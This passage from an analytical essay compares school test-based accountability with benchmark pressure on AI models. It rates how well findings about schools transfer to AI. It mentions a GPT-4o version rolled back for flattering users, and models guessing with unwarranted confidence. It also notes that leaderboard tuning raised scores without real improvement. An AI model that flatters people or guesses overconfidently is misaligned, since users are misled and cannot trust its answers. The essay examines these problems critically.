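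Developers can also undo their mistakes faster than schools can. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within days of noticing the flattery, and a developer can retrain a model on examples of the behaviour it wants. A school can't return pupils to the state they were in before a bad policy. But someone has to notice the problem first. OpenAI noticed the blatant flattery within a weekend, but a slight tendency to overstate confidence could take much longer to notice.

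Schools and AI models also differ in scale. Thousands of schools respond to the same test in different ways, and a bad habit in one school stays there, whereas a bad habit in a single model can affect hundreds of millions of people. If a model answered 100 million factual questions a day, one additional confident error per thousand answers would mean 100,000 more errors daily. A shift could therefore be worth correcting in a chatbot even if it would be too small to worry a head teacher.

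Because models can be copied, a developer can give identical copies different rewards and ask each one thousands of questions, an experiment that nobody could run on children. But AI lacks the variation in stakes that made the best school studies possible. Holbein and Ladd could study many schools close to a cut-off with real consequences. Only a few developers compete for the top of a leaderboard, and no official threshold separates those under pressure from those who are safe.

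### Which findings carry over

The table shows how confidently one can apply the main findings about schools to AI. The ratings are judgements, based on whether the cause of each finding is also present in AI and whether experiments on models are consistent with it.

| Finding in schools | Confidence for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise more than the ability they stand for | High | Developers can also prepare for a predictable test, and Arena data raised a model's ArenaHard score with little benefit elsewhere |
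| Effort moves towards whatever counts | Fairly high | This depends on organisations' choices, though developers can pick their benchmarks |
| Pressure also produces some real improvement | Moderate | Training on right answers can teach real skills, but the amount depends on the test |
| Penalties for errors reduce guessing | High for direction, low for size | Models respond to a stated penalty, but the four that Kalai and colleagues tested adjusted too little |
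| Conduct that doesn't count gets worse | Low | The evidence in schools is mixed, and the causes may be specific to children |
| Tests make low achievers anxious and lower their self-esteem | Very low | The effect depends on comparison with classmates and on fear of failure |

The fifth row matters most for dispositions, but the evidence from schools is least useful there. Holbein and Ladd found more misbehaviour, while Reback and colleagues found no loss of enjoyment. Both results can be right because the outcomes are different, but neither outcome has a close equivalent in a model. A class may become unruly because its teachers are busy elsewhere, whereas neglect by developers can only leave a model with a habit it already had.

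Guessing left over from pretraining may be such a habit, and North Carolina's attendance figures are the useful comparison for it. Schools there improved attendance only at the levels where it counted, which suggests that developers would work harder on honesty if a prominent benchmark scored it, though they might do only as much as the benchmark could detect.
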